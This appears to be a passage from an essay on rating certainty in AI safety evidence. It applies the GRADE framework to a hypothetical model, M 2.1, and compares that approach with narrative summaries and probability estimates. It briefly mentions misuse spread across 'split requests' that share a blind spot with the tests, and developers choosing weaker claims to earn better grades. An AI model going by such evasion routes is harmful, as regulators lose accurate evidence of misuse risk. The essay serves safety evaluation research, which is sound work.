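The summary does not recommend an action, because the grade alone is not enough to choose one. Srivastava and Sah would have the regulator decide in advance how much confidence each action requires, and set a higher standard where a mistake could kill people.

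### A second rater

Another reasonable rater could rate the same file low instead of very low. This rater also takes off one level for the withheld logs, but none for the preview version, because the developer says it differs from M 2.1 only in minor ways. The second rater takes off one level for imprecision instead of two. Guyatt and colleagues would usually take off two because the interval crosses both +10 and −10, but the second rater thinks a regulator worried about attacks need not care whether the model might hinder novices.

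The first rater can reply that an increase of 25 points would nearly triple the success rate, so the result is very uncertain even if only increases matter. Neither rater has made a mistake. Under Core GRADE, the first would write that they are very uncertain whether the model materially helps novices, and the second would write that the model "may" make little or no difference.

The raters' marks show what they disagree about. Their disagreement about the preview version is factual, and the developer could help settle it by documenting the changes or repeating part of the trial with M 2.1. Their disagreement about imprecision depends partly on what the regulator cares about, so more data alone would not settle it. If the raters published only an agreed grade, the regulator would not learn that it had to answer one of these questions itself.

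The threshold matters even more. If the regulator had set it at 5 extra successes per 100 novices instead of 10, the observed difference of 6.7 would exceed it. Under Core GRADE, the raters would then rate their certainty in the opposite claim, that M 2.1 materially helps novices. The second rater's grade would still be low, but the conclusion would change from "may make little or no difference" to "may materially help".

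The developer could also get a better grade by claiming less. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between making a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker claim with more. If the developer claimed only that M 2.1 adds fewer than 30 successes per 100 novices, the whole interval would lie below the threshold, and the second rater's grade would rise to moderate. A reader who saw only "moderate certainty of no material help" could easily miss that "no material help" here allows almost 30 extra successes per 100 novices.

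### Compared with a plain narrative

A narrative summary of the same file might read:

> The model gave no harmful answers to 500 misuse prompts and no help in 40 staged conversations. A randomised trial found no significant difference between novices with and without the model. An outside review found nothing to contradict the developer's claim. Two incidents have been reported.

Every sentence in the paragraph is true, but together they are much more reassuring than the evidence justifies. The sentence about the trial is the most misleading. Suppose the true success rate without the model is 13.3%. Six successes among 30 novices would then be about 1.5 times as likely if the model raised the rate by 10 percentage points as if it had no effect. So the trial that "found no significant difference" is slight evidence that the model gives material help.

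A narrative by a better writer could include the withheld logs, the repeated prompts and the split requests, and might be more informative than the table. It could also explain how the items depend on one another, which GRADE's five reasons do not cover. But grading requires the rater to consider every reason, so omissions are easier to notice. Most of the regulator's half page is narrative anyway, and the grade mainly keeps readers from taking a list of clean results as proof of safety.

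### Compared with a numerical probability

An official could instead estimate the probability that M 2.1 materially helps novices. Suppose the official starts at even odds between no help and a 10-point increase. The trial divides the odds of no help by 1.5, and the incidents divide them by 2 (an invented figure). If the prompts, the behaviour test and the review are independent, together they multiply the odds by 8, and the official ends up 73% sure that the model gives no help. If they share the blind spot described above, together they multiply the odds by only 2.5, and the official ends up 45% sure.

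The calculation, unlike the grade, shows that the conclusion depends heavily on whether the tests share a blind spot. But most of its inputs are guesses, and a reader who saw only "73%" would not know that.

Another approach is to divide a safety case into steps and combine the confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of a case about cyberattacks, which argued that a company could detect a new kind of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. With the same illustrative inputs, multiplying the probabilities gave about 20% confidence in the conclusion, while adding up the doubts gave a minimum of 0%. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each of the seven steps would need about 99.3%. The calculation also treated the steps as independent, although the same staff and budget might support all of them. The team still found the exercise useful for improving the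 case.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the expected damage from nine kinds of AI-assisted attack. Its models combine the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage from each attack. A grade for M 2.1 covers none of these factors, so it cannot show whether a 10-point increase would cause a few more break-ins or thousands.

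Nine experts estimated how AI would change each factor in one of these models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. One expert's estimate was a third of the level without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked that baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their specific numbers for decisions yet, but they argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also expects many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to be hard to apply to frontier AI, because the systems are unpredictable and so much about them is uncertain, though it expects some techniques to transfer.

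For M 2.1, the probability is more useful for deciding what to test next than as a reported result. The regulator can change one assumption at a time and see that a single test with split requests would probably be more informative than 500 more prompts like the first ones.
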